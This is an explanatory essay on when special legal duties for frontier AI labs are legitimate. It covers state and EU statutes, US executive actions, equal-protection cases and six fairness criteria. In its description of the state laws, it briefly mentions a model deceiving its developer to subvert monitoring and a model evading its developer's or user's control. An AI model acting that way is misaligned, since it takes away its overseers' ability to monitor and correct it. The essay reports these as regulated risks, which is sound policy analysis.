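# When is it legitimate to regulate AI labs differently from other technology firms?

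## Which rules already single out AI labs

AI labs, also called frontier developers, are firms that train AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time. Since 2024 the European Union and three American states have enacted duties for these firms that other technology companies do not have, and in 2026 the US federal government set up a voluntary review of their most capable models before release. Supporters of treating AI labs differently usually argue that frontier models are dual-use, meaning they have ordinary civilian uses but can also cause serious harm, and that they may concentrate economic or political power in few hands. Opponents doubt that the danger is new and that legislators can pick out the right firms, and some suspect that the real motive is rivalry or spite.

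The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, requires a large AI lab to regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from its own internal use of its models. The default interval is three months. A payroll software company, even one ten times the lab's size, can run an experimental program on its own servers for years without reporting it to that office.

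### The firms and their models

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have a clear lead in advanced models, according to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), an article from the Center for American Progress, a progressive policy institute in Washington. The article also lists Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft among the American developers, and DeepSeek and Moonshot AI among the Chinese ones. OpenAI and Anthropic are separate companies whose main business is AI models. Google DeepMind is a division of Google, while Meta and Microsoft build models alongside social networks and office software. But even Anthropic has close ties to large technology firms, which are among its biggest investors, suppliers and customers, according to *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026). Under SB 53, a lab must add in the revenue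 of its affiliates, meaning companies that control it or share an owner with it, so a small lab within a very large company counts as large. An investor's revenue is not counted if the investor doesn't control the lab.

To train a model, a lab starts with a very large set of numbers, called weights. A training program feeds in text, images or code, measures how far the model's output is from a target, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the gap, repeating this many times. Anyone with a copy of the finished weights and the necessary hardware can run the model, which is why all three state laws require large labs to describe how they protect unreleased weights. Some developers publish the weights of their models, called open-weight models, so that anyone can run and alter them.

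In ordinary usage, a frontier model is a general-purpose model that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time. The states instead use a fixed threshold for compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that training takes. They define a frontier model as a "foundation model", which learns from broad data, produces general output and adapts to many tasks, whose training took more than 10^26 operations. California counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards that total as well as the original training run. Because the threshold is fixed, a model can remain a frontier model in law after more capable models have overtaken it.

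### Three kinds of trigger

Use-based rules depend on what people do with AI. The EU's AI Act (2024) sets requirements for software that ranks job applicants, regardless of who built it or how capable its model is. Model-based rules depend on a property of the model. The same Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" once its training compute passes a set threshold, and it puts extra duties on the provider. Entity-based rules depend on a property of the firm. SB 53 reserves its heavier duties for developers that meet a compute test and also have more than $500 million in annual revenue, so it combines the model-based and entity-based approaches.

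Some AI statutes do not single out labs. California already required developers of generative AI to post documentation about their training data, and the legislature's description of the rule includes no compute or revenue threshold.

### What the rules require

The table lists the six main instruments. Its entries for New York and Illinois rely on law firm summaries, Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

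| Instrument | Whom it covers | Main duties | Force and status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules on general-purpose models with systemic risk | Providers of the most compute-intensive general-purpose models | Evaluate models, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, keep models secure | Binding; duties began in August 2025, the Commission's enforcement powers a year later |
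| California SB 53 | Frontier developers, with heavier duties for large ones | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model; report critical incidents within 15 days; protect whistleblowers | Binding since January 2026; fines up to $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | As in California | Much as in California, but with 72 hours for incident reports and a statement of ownership | Law, with effect from January 1, 2027; fines up to $1 million, then $3 million |
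| Illinois SB 315 | As in California | Much as in New York, plus a yearly independent audit and a share of the regulator's costs | Law, with effect from January 1, 2027; frameworks and audits start in 2028; fines as in New York |
| Executive Order 14409 (June 2, 2026) | Developers of models that pass a classified capability threshold | Give the government up to 30 days' early access | Voluntary; framework reportedly complete since August, but secret |
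| White House accord (September 29, 2026) | Six signatory companies | Internal controls, an external auditor, a board committee | Voluntary; no legal force |

The state statutes center on catastrophic risk, which they define as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. The definition does not cover biased hiring decisions or defamatory output. It also excludes information that people can already find elsewhere in substantially similar form. Through that exclusion, California's statute includes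 a test of marginal risk, the harm a technology adds beyond what was already possible without it.

SB 53 requires each large developer to write and publish its own framework, covering matters such as risk thresholds, mitigations and the use of outside evaluators. The state can fine a developer that breaks its framework, but the law doesn't set a level of safety that a model must reach. The legislature found that the major labs had already adopted such frameworks voluntarily, so the penalty is the main change for them. Smaller frontier developers have fewer duties. They must produce a short factual report on each new model, report incidents, and protect employees who raise concerns. But the penalty clause names only large developers, so the Attorney General could not use it to fine a smaller one that failed to report an incident.

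The duty to report critical safety incidents also covers less than its name suggests. The theft of a model's weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to subvert monitoring counts even if no one is injured, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows materially increased catastrophic risk. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell the appropriate authority within 24 hours.

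New York's legislature borrowed most of this and added to it. According to Wiley, the 72 hours start when the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. A privately held large developer must also identify everyone who owns 5 percent or more of it, or has done so in the past five years. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will receive the filings and can write further reporting rules, so it is hard to judge how demanding the New York law will be until the office has used that power.

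Illinois went furthest. From 2028 each large developer must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it follows its framework. Neither side may hold a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the result. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. From January 2027 a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in Illinois unless it has a current disclosure statement on file and has paid a fee. This requirement is a form of registration, since it depends on paperwork and payment, not on a finding that the model is safe. Morrison Foerster puts the penalty for operating without a current statement at $1,000 a day plus the money owed. California is moving in the same direction on audits. Ramzanali and Lenhart report that it will soon begin to designate and oversee independent organisations that verify AI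 risks.

According to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, the definitions and duties in the three states are nearly identical, and OpenAI has endorsed them as the basis of a de facto national standard. At least one of the largest labs therefore finds the burden bearable.

The EU's AI Act reaches the same labs, because any provider that places a model on the European market must comply, wherever it is based. Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to carry out adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents to the authorities, and protect the model and its hardware. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), another law firm's analysis, groups these duties with those of California and New York, since all of them make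 developers assess and disclose how they manage risk. The European rule differs in two ways that matter for fair treatment. It has no revenue test, so a small company with a very large model falls under the same article as Google. It also makes mitigation itself a legal duty, whereas California enforces whatever mitigations a lab has promised.

### The federal review and the accord

President Trump's order of June 2 created the first federal procedure for examining frontier models before release based on their cyber capabilities, though it opens with a refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation" (White House, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). The order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to develop a classified benchmarking process and set the threshold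 at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model" (McDermott, *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, 2026). The developer of such a model can then give the government up to 30 days of access before releasing it to other "trusted partners", who use their early access to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. An earlier draft had allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials had pushed for 14 (BGR, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order*, 2026).

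Whether a model faces review thus depends on what it can do, but developers cannot read the test. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that reviewing dual-use models is reasonable in principle but wants developers to be able to predict, before training ends, whether their models will qualify. Export-control officials have done something similar for decades. They publish thresholds, such as bit lengths for encryption, while keeping their assessment methods classified. The White House has declined to publish the AI framework. Roughly 100 organisations have early access, on criteria that nobody outside the process has seen.

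The review is voluntary on paper. The order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", and De Mooy notes that it gives the government no statutory authority to make companies hand over their models. Whether the review is voluntary in practice is less clear. On June 26, two weeks after the Commerce Department had used export controls to cut off Anthropic's newest models, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 as a limited preview at the government's request. Axios reported on July 8 that the administration had approved a broad launch. The Center for American Progress concludes that the administration now runs a de facto licensing system. That is an opponent's reading, and OpenAI may have had reasons of its own to cooperate. But HSF Kramer (2026), a law firm writing for business clients, makes much the same point in more measured terms, saying that the threat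 of sudden export controls creates significant risk for any developer that doesn't take part.

The accord of September 29 is even less binding. Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it, and *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) describes it as voluntary. No court can enforce it, so it is relevant here only as a sign of what the signatories will accept in public.

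### Bills in Congress

Congress had passed no comprehensive AI statute by the start of December 2026. The leading candidate is the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced in the House on July 23. Their June draft would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The bill covers only developers that train models above the states' compute threshold, and would require incident reports, independent audits and continuing safety assessments. It would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, deployment or internal use of a model that presents "an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). None of the three state laws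 contains a comparable emergency power.

The sponsors have since come to disagree about how far the bill should override state law. The introduced text would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reported that Trahan published an outline in November that would preserve state laws that are more protective. Obernolte had not agreed to her changes when *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) was published. Other proposals go much further. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency exists.

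Democrats won both chambers in November, which improves the odds of some legislation, but the president, who would have to sign it, has spent a year trying to weaken state rules. In December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge them in court. *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) notes that none of these federal efforts has been a statute. The three state laws remain on the books. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that a state legislator, an industry lobbyist and a privacy advocate disagreed about most things, but none of them predicted a comprehensive federal law within a year.

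### The law that binds every technology firm

Without these rules, AI labs would still be subject to laws that apply to companies generally. Product liability law lets people sue the maker of a defective product that injures them, although American courts have not settled when software counts as a product. Antitrust law forbids any company to fix prices with its rivals or to monopolise a market by unlawful means. The Federal Trade Commission has policed unfair or deceptive practices online since the mid-1990s, under powers that do not depend on what technology a company sells. According to Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026), the June order directs the Attorney General to prioritise enforcing existing federal criminal statutes against anyone who uses AI to break into computers. That instruction applies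 to hackers regardless of who built their tools.

Export control law is also general, since it covers chips, encryption and many other goods. Before June 2026 the government had applied it to AI hardware, and the action against Anthropic was the first use of export controls to restrict foreign access to frontier models, according to HSF Kramer.

Most general law applies after someone has done wrong or suffered harm, whereas the rules for labs require a company to look for dangers in advance and tell the state or the public what it found. These rules add to general law rather than replace it. SB 53's duties apply in addition to all others, and the FRONTIER Act as introduced would leave generally applicable law in place. A defender of special rules therefore has to show that general law leaves a gap, and that the gap is wider for labs than for other firms. Ramzanali and Lenhart think the gap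 is wide for the whole sector. They say American authorities have spent decades stretching statutes written for other industries to cover search engines, data brokers and cloud companies. They argue that rules for a handful of frontier labs may be necessary but leave those neighbouring markets as they were, and they want Congress to create an expert agency to oversee all of them.

Other technology firms also have duties of their own. Congress has long written privacy law for one line of business at a time, such as the Video Privacy Protection Act of 1988 for video rental. The EU's Digital Services Act sets duties by size. Online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union must assess the systemic risks of their services each year, pay for independent audits and contribute to the cost of their own supervision. These duties are very close to those Illinois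 will impose on labs. The Digital Markets Act adds obligations for "gatekeepers", companies that control important routes between businesses and their customers. Gatekeepers may not, for example, favor their own products over rivals' in rankings. Google and Meta have both sets of duties for their platforms, in addition to any they have as AI developers.

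## What makes it legitimate to single out a class of firms

The online retailers Zalando and Amazon challenged the Digital Services Act's threshold of 45 million users in court, arguing that it breaks the principle that the law must treat like cases alike. Both lost in 2025. Opponents of special duties for AI labs appeal to the same principle, but it settles little on its own, because any two firms are alike in some ways and different in others. Google and a payroll company both write software and employ accountants, but only Google trains frontier models. Whether that difference should matter to the law depends on the law's purpose.

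A rule is legitimate, in the sense used here, if the firms it burdens have good reason to accept it as fair, even if they would rather not have it. This is a higher standard than legality, but court cases are a good place to start because courts have had to apply the principle to real companies and statutes.

### Comparing the class with the aim

In 1949 Joseph Tussman and Jacobus tenBroek published "The Equal Protection of the Laws". The title comes from the Fourteenth Amendment, which forbids American states to deny anyone that protection. Their method starts with the purpose of a law, which is usually to prevent some harm, and compares everyone who contributes to the harm with everyone the law covers. In an ideal law the two groups are identical. A law is over-inclusive if it covers people who don't contribute to the harm and under-inclusive if it misses people who do, and many laws are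 both.

The US Supreme Court decided Railway Express v. New York in the same year. New York City had banned commercial advertising on vehicles, except for advertisements related to the vehicle owner's business, according to the Robert H. Jackson Center's *Supreme Court Opinions*. A court convicted Railway Express, a parcel carrier, for selling advertising space on its trucks to unrelated companies. The city defended the ban as a traffic safety measure, arguing that advertisements distract people on the road. The table uses invented trucks to compare the ban with that aim.

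| | Distracts drivers | Does not distract drivers |
|---|---|---|
| The city bans it | A parcel truck with a huge poster for a circus | A parcel truck with a small, plain notice for another firm (over-inclusion) |
| The city allows it | A department store's truck with an equally huge poster for its own sale (under-inclusion) | A truck with no advertising |

The Supreme Court upheld the ban without dissent. Justice Douglas wrote that the city might have concluded that owners who advertise their own goods cause less of a traffic problem. He added that a government can deal with one part of a problem without dealing with all of it.

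Justice Jackson agreed with the result but wrote a separate opinion, which is now better known than the Court's. He thought the best practical protection against unreasonable government is to make officials apply their rules generally. If everyone has to obey a bad rule, voters will punish the officials responsible, a risk officials avoid when they can pick a few targets. Jackson also pointed out that striking down a rule on equality grounds leaves the legislature free to pass it again with wider coverage. He voted for the city because he saw a real difference between advertising one's own business and selling advertising space.

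Jackson's argument applies to AI labs, but more to small ones than to large ones. There are only a few frontier developers, so a legislator who backed a harsh rule would lose few votes. The largest labs can make up for their small numbers with money and lobbyists, but a small developer that crosses a legal threshold has much less protection.

Tussman and tenBroek considered over-inclusion worse than under-inclusion because it burdens people who have nothing to do with the harm. In an under-inclusive law, everyone covered at least contributes to the problem, and the legislature may be planning to cover the rest later. However, under-inclusion can also indicate that the legislature has exempted its friends.

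### What American courts require

Galloway (1989), in *Basic Equal Protection Analysis*, divides the merits of an American equality claim into two questions: whether the government used a classification, and whether it has a sufficient justification for it. For most business regulation, courts accept almost any justification. In FCC v. Beach Communications (1993), satellite television companies challenged a federal law that required a local franchise for systems linking separately owned apartment buildings but exempted systems linking buildings under common ownership. The Supreme Court upheld the law because it could think of plausible reasons for the distinction. It held that a legislature may rely on "rational speculation unsupported by evidence or empirical data", and that the reason used to uphold a law doesn't have to be one the legislators had in mind.

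A law fails this test if its only purpose is to harm an unpopular group. In 1971 Congress stopped giving food stamps to households whose members were not all related. The exclusion affected people such as Jacinta Moreno, a diabetic woman who shared a home and expenses with another woman who helped care for her. The sparse legislative history indicated that Congress wanted to keep "hippies" out of the program. In Department of Agriculture v. Moreno (1973), the Supreme Court held that "a bare congressional desire to harm a politically unpopular group" is not a legitimate government interest. The Court also rejected the government's argument that the exclusion prevented fraud. The statute already had other provisions against fraud, and people with enough money could rearrange their households to stay eligible, so in practice the exclusion fell on those too poor to do so.

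A government can also single out one person. Grace Olech asked the village of Willowbrook, Illinois, to connect her home to the water supply. The village demanded a 33-foot easement across her land, although it asked other owners for only 15 feet. Olech alleged that the village was acting out of ill will because she had sued it before. In Village of Willowbrook v. Olech (2000), the Supreme Court allowed her claim to proceed, holding that a "class of one" can bring an equality claim if the government intentionally treated that person differently from others in the same position without a rational basis. The Court did not need to consider ill will, since she had alleged that the demand was "irrational and wholly arbitrary". Justice Breyer worried that this could turn ordinary zoning mistakes into constitutional cases, and he agreed with the result only because Olech had also alleged ill will.

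A law that names one person can be valid. The US Constitution forbids bills of attainder, which are laws that punish an identifiable person or group without a trial. In 1974 Congress passed a statute that named Richard Nixon and took control of his presidential papers and tapes. Nixon argued that this was a bill of attainder. In Nixon v. Administrator of General Services (1977), the Supreme Court called him "a legitimate class of one" because earlier presidents' papers were already in libraries, while he had made an agreement that provided for the eventual destruction of the tapes. The Court also found that the law did not impose anything historically regarded as punishment, that it served a purpose other than punishment, and that Congress had not intended to punish him. A statute that names one AI lab could survive on the same reasoning if the legislature can explain why the problem arises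 only at that lab.

Courts are more demanding when a law burdens speech. Minnesota taxed the paper and ink that publishers used, but exempted the first $100,000 worth each year. Only 11 publishers had to pay anything in 1974, and the Minneapolis Star and Tribune Company paid about two-thirds of the total. In Minneapolis Star v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue (1983), the Supreme Court struck down the tax, although it found no evidence of a hostile motive. The state argued that the company was paying less than it would have under the ordinary sales tax. In an argument like Jackson's, the Court replied that a state with a special tax on newspapers can threaten to raise it, because the increase would not face the resistance that a tax on all businesses would provoke. The state needed to justify the difference by "some special characteristic of the press", and it could not.

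TikTok lost its case because the Court did find special characteristics. A 2024 statute named TikTok and its Chinese parent company, ByteDance, and in effect required ByteDance to sell the app or have it lose access to American app stores and hosting services. In TikTok v. Garland (2025), the Court assumed that the law affected free speech but upheld it unanimously. It relied on the app's 170 million American users, the sensitive data it collected about them, and the Chinese government's potential control over the company. Many other apps collect data too, but the Court didn't think Congress had to deal with all of them at once. It also stressed that its ruling was narrow and a law aimed at any other speaker would need its own inquiry.

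It is unclear how much of an AI lab's work American courts would treat as speech. The lenient test will probably apply to a rule about the security of model weights. A rule about the content of a model's replies to users would be harder to classify.

### What European courts require

EU law starts from a similar principle, which forbids treating comparable situations differently, or different situations alike, without an objective justification. In the leading case on industrial regulation, steel companies led by Arcelor challenged the market in greenhouse gas permits that the EU created in 2003. The EU required steelworks to take part but left out chemical plants and producers of non-ferrous metals such as aluminium. The steel companies objected that plastics and aluminium competed with steel, and that their producers emitted the same gases.

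The European Court of Justice, in *Société Arcelor Atlantique et Lorraine and Others v Premier ministre* (2008), accepted half of this argument. It held that whether industries are comparable depends on the purpose of the law. Since all greenhouse gas emissions can contribute to dangerous climate change, the three industries were comparable, whether or not they competed with one another. The EU therefore had to justify treating them differently with an objective and reasonable criterion related to a lawful aim, and the difference in treatment had to be proportionate to that aim. The legislature had the burden of proving that the criterion existed and had to give judges enough information to check.

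The EU institutions gave two main reasons for including steel but not chemicals or non-ferrous metals. First, steel had emitted 174.8 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 1990, compared with 26.2 million for chemicals and 16.2 million for non-ferrous metals. Second, the whole scheme covered only about 10,000 installations, and adding about 34,000 chemical installations might have disrupted a new and complicated system. The Court accepted both reasons. The steel companies had pointed out that the scheme included pulp and paper, which emitted only 10.6 million tonnes, less than the excluded metals. The Court did not answer this directly. The companies also said the EU could have covered only the big chemical sites, since just 96 sites produced nearly 59 percent of that industry's emissions. The Court dismissed the figure because it counted sites, each of which might contain several installations.

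The Court allowed a legislature that is building a new and complex system to proceed step by step, on two conditions. It must choose the first industries by objective criteria, using the technical and scientific information available at the time, and it must review its choice at reasonable intervals. The European Commission had already proposed adding chemicals and aluminium by the time of the judgment. Arcelor is probably the most useful precedent for rules on AI labs, although it doesn't bind American states. It lets a government begin with the largest sources of a risk if the government keeps checking whether others belong in the class.

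The Digital Services Act cases concern a rule that singles out platforms by size. Zalando sells its own clothes and also hosts other sellers, and only the hosting makes it an "online platform" under the Act. Zalando estimated from the value of the hosted sellers' sales that about 30 million people a month used that part of its site. The Commission counted all of its visitors, more than 83 million. The judges accepted the higher figure because Zalando could not separate the people who had seen other sellers' listings from those who had not, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *The General Court dismisses Zalando's appeal against the designation* (2025). Zalando also argued that user numbers are a poor guide to how dangerous a platform is. The court disagreed, reasoning that a large marketplace can expose a significant part of the EU's population to dangerous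 goods, according to the law firm A&L Goodbody's analysis *Zalando v Commission* (2025).

Zalando appealed in November 2025, complaining of over-inclusion. It says the court's broad reading of third-party content could bring in companies ranging from media to supermarkets, according to Retail Gazette's *Zalando escalates DSA dispute to EU Court of Justice* (2025). The Commission has used the case to answer American critics of the Act. European Interest's *Fashion retailer Zalando loses EU court battle* quotes a spokesperson who said the rules do not discriminate, since they also apply to European companies such as Zalando. Zalando's presence in the class is some evidence against national bias, but it doesn't show that the Commission drew the class well.

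The General Court of the European Union examined equal treatment in more detail in *Amazon EU Sàrl v European Commission* (2025), where it considered three comparisons. Amazon first argued that marketplaces should not have the same duties as social networks because they are less risky. The court answered that people can also use marketplaces to spread illegal content and sell illegal goods. Amazon then argued that dangerous goods are more common on small marketplaces, which are exempt from the extra duties. The court replied that a big marketplace can expose far more people to such goods. It also rejected a good record as a reason for exemption, because a platform that has checked its listings effectively so far could still cause widespread harm later. Finally, Amazon compared itself with online shops that sell only their own products. The court found this comparison inexact because a shop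 knows what it is offering, whereas a marketplace carries listings from millions of sellers and the law exempts it from liability for illegal ones it doesn't know about.

Amazon also argued that the EU could have used a more careful test than counting users. The Commission had considered judging each platform by its social and economic effects, but concluded that this would be slower, more expensive and less certain. The court accepted that explanation. It added that a less restrictive option would not be enough to make the law invalid, because a measure in this field is unlawful only if it is "manifestly inappropriate". Amazon said it would appeal, according to AFP's *EU court confirms Amazon subject to bloc's digital rules* (2025).

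### Why a lawful rule can still be unfair

Courts defer to legislatures on economic regulation because voters can remove legislators, and because judges are not well placed to weigh technical evidence. A court that upholds a rule under a lenient test is therefore deciding only that the legislature was entitled to make the choice, whether or not it chose well.

The courts in the cases above did not require lawmakers to do much of what a regulated company could reasonably ask for. In Beach, Congress didn't have to produce evidence or give its real reason. In Amazon, the General Court held that the EU can legislate without an impact assessment, and that even a badly flawed one would not by itself make the law disproportionate. The burden of proof also shifted toward the company. The legislature had to demonstrate its criterion in Arcelor, but in Amazon the court repeatedly faulted the company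 for not producing evidence for its claims, such as the claim that dangerous goods don't spread faster on a large platform.

Judges have good reasons to be this cautious, but those reasons don't apply to a legislator deciding how to vote or a citizen judging the result. Legislators can call witnesses, commission studies and compare alternatives. If a legislature imposes a costly duty on a few companies without having done so, the companies have a fair complaint, even though they would lose in court.

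### General rules and official discretion

Tussman and tenBroek's method tests whom a rule covers, but not whether anyone can find out what the rule is. The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller dealt with that question in *The Morality of Law* (1964), through a story about a king named Rex who fails to make law in eight ways. Rex decides every case separately, without general rules. He keeps his rules secret, applies them to past conduct, and writes them so that nobody can understand them. His rules contradict one another, demand the impossible, and change so often that people can't plan. When he finally writes the rules properly, his officials ignore them. Fuller argued that a total failure in any one of these respects means there is no legal system, because people have nothing to follow.

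The classified threshold in the June 2026 executive order is a bigger problem by Fuller's standard than anything in the three state laws, because developers can't plan for it. Defenders of the order could reply that the review is voluntary, and that publishing a detailed test of hacking ability might help attackers. That is partly convincing, but it doesn't explain why the government has also kept the rest of the framework secret.

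The economist Friedrich Hayek, in *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960), wanted government to act through general rules that people know in advance. He accepted that some rules have to apply to particular groups, because some properties belong only to some people. His test for these rules was whether people inside and outside the group both regard the distinction as justified. Not everyone has to agree, but opinion shouldn't depend on whether a person belongs to the group.

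On this test, OpenAI's support for the definitions in the state laws is some evidence that those definitions are fair. But a large company may welcome a burden that will be heavier for its future rivals, so the biggest labs' approval is better evidence if smaller developers also approve.

The stability that Hayek and Fuller valued is hard to combine with the duty to review in Arcelor. AI changes so fast that a fixed class will soon be wrong, but changing the class every few months would repeat one of the mistakes of Fuller's King Rex. A legislature can reduce the problem by announcing in advance when it will review the class and what evidence would lead it to change it.

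Sometimes general rules are not enough, and governments give officials discretion. Bank examiners, for example, can inspect a bank's records and press it to change a risky practice before it has broken any specific rule. *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, calls this supervision. Supervisors have powers to gather information and a lot of freedom in how they use them, at times with limited accountability. The paper therefore proposes three conditions for using supervision:

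- No other approach to regulation can achieve the objective.
- The objective is important enough to outweigh the risks of giving public servants discretion.
- Supervision is able to achieve the objective.

The paper argues that supervision of frontier developers is warranted because no other form of regulation can avoid the risks of AI and also keep its benefits. This is hard to establish so far, because the state disclosure laws are too new for anyone to know whether disclosure is enough. Jackson's concern also applies, since an official with wide discretion over five or six companies can easily favor one of them or punish another. The second condition therefore deserves more weight than it would in an industry with thousands of firms.

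### Arguments, motives and government purposes

People who argue about AI regulation often focus on each other's motives, but a person's motives don't determine whether their argument is sound. Suppose the head of a large lab tells a legislature that frontier models could help terrorists and asks it to require licenses. A critic replies that he only wants to keep out smaller competitors. The critic may be right about him, but the way to find out whether the models could help terrorists is to test them. Likewise, an investor who opposes licenses because they would reduce his profits may still have a good argument.

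A speaker's motive matters when the audience has to take his word. Labs run many of their safety tests privately and publish only a summary. If a lab reports a danger that would justify a law it wants, and nobody outside the lab can repeat the test, it makes sense to discount the report. Once independent testers have obtained the same result, the lab's motive no longer matters.

Congress owes people a public reason for how it uses its power over them. That is why dislike of hippies could invalidate the food stamp exclusion in Moreno, although it would not refute an argument about fraud. A private citizen who dislikes hippies is free to argue against giving them food stamps, and others can judge the argument on its merits. Lobbyists' motives, however, don't automatically become the state's. A legislator may adopt a self-interested company's proposal because she has checked it and thinks it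 will protect the public.

Governments often act for several reasons at once. In TikTok v. Garland, the government relied on both data collection and the risk that China would manipulate what Americans saw in the app. TikTok argued that the second reason was an illegitimate attempt to control speech. The Court decided that it didn't have to resolve this, because the record showed that Congress would have passed the same law because of data collection alone. A useful way to deal with mixed motives in general is to set aside the suspect reason and ask whether the government would still have done the same thing. American courts faced disputes about the government's real reasons again in 2026, in Anthropic's cases against the federal government.

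### Six criteria

None of these courts or writers offers a complete test of whether special rules for a class of firms are legitimate. The six criteria below combine ideas from their work.

1. Relevant difference: the firms in the class have a trait that other firms lack, or have to a much smaller degree, and the trait contributes to the harm that the government wants to prevent.
2. Evidence: the government has grounds for believing this, and outsiders can check them as far as security allows.
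3. Fit: the legal definition covers most of the firms in the industry that have the trait, and few that don't.
4. Proportionality: the burden helps to reduce the harm, is no heavier than an equally effective alternative, and is not excessive for what it achieves.
5. Consistency: the government places similar duties on firms in other industries that have the same trait, or explains why not and commits to reviewing the question.
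6. Fair procedure: the rule is public and stable enough to plan around, a firm can find out why it is covered and contest the decision, and officials are not acting out of hostility or favoritism.

A rule that singles out a class of firms must rest on a relevant difference between those firms and others, and a good appeals process can't make up for the lack of one. The other criteria are mostly matters of degree, and a legislature can often fix a failure to meet them by amending the rule. The evidence required also depends on the burden the rule imposes. A duty to report test results costs firms little and is easy to reverse, so a government can justify it with weaker evidence than it would need for a ban.

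A hypothetical law shows how the criteria work together. Suppose a state legislature fears that AI models could help untrained people make a dangerous virus. It passes a law covering every company that is headquartered in the state and employs more than 500 AI researchers. Each company must submit every new model to a state laboratory, which has 60 days to test it and can block its release.

The law singles out AI labs because their products differ from most software in a relevant way. A model that can guide an untrained person through dangerous work with viruses contributes to any resulting harm, and most software can't do this. The evidence that models can provide such guidance is weaker. The legislature heard from two scientists who had seen a model answer difficult questions about viruses correctly, but neither had compared the model's help with what a person could learn from textbooks.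 Their testimony may be enough to justify required testing, but it is not enough to justify a power to block a model's release.

The law is a poor fit for the danger it addresses. The number of researchers is easy to count but has little to do with the danger, so the law covers a car manufacturer with 900 researchers whose models steer vehicles and contain no knowledge of biology, but misses a lab of 40 people with a very capable model. It also misses any lab in another state that sells to the same customers.

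The law is also disproportionate. Every model has to wait up to 60 days, including minor updates and models that can't discuss biology. A short screening test could clear most of them within a day or two and still catch the dangerous ones.

Whether the state is consistent in singling out AI labs depends on how it treats other firms that contribute to the same harm. Companies that make DNA to order, for example, could supply the material for a dangerous virus. The state is being consistent if it already requires them to screen their orders. Otherwise, it has to explain why it started with AI.

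The procedure is partly fair. The statute is public and applies only to future releases, but the laboratory keeps its pass mark secret, and a company that it turns down has no right of appeal. Suppose also that the bill's sponsor told a rally that the law would teach one company a lesson. His remark would give a court reason to ask whether the legislature would have passed the law without the grudge, though it wouldn't change what the models can do or the evidence about it.

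The legislature could fix most of this without giving up its aim. It could drop the requirements on number of researchers and headquarters, and screen every model on sale in the state for the dangerous ability. Only models that failed the screening would take the full test, under a published standard and with a right of appeal. The legislature would still need better evidence to justify a power to block releases.

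## The case from dual-use: the same model can help and harm

The invented state law rested on a fear that a model useful to biologists might also help someone make a virus. Most defenses of special duties for AI labs start from a fear of this kind. The first full statement of the argument came from Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, a white paper with 24 listed authors, several of whom worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft. It runs roughly as follows:

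1. Frontier models are general-purpose, so an ability that helps most users can help a few of them cause severe harm.
2. Dangerous abilities can appear without warning, and developers may not find them before release.
3. Developers cannot reliably stop people from misusing a model that is in wide use.
4. Copies of the model, or rival models that are just as capable, can soon reach people whom no regulator controls.
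5. Rules for particular uses, such as policing or power grids, therefore come too late or cover the wrong people.
6. Governments should therefore place duties on developers, starting before release.

Anderljung and colleagues call the risk of surprise abilities the "unexpected capabilities problem". As developers add computing power and data, a model's average error falls smoothly, but particular skills, such as unscrambling words or answering questions in Farsi, sometimes appear suddenly. Other researchers dispute this pattern, as Anderljung and colleagues acknowledge. Abilities also turn up after release, so a test before release can miss abilities that the model will have a year later. Users found that some models solve problems better when told to reason step by step, and customers can connect a model to a search engine or train it further on specialist data.

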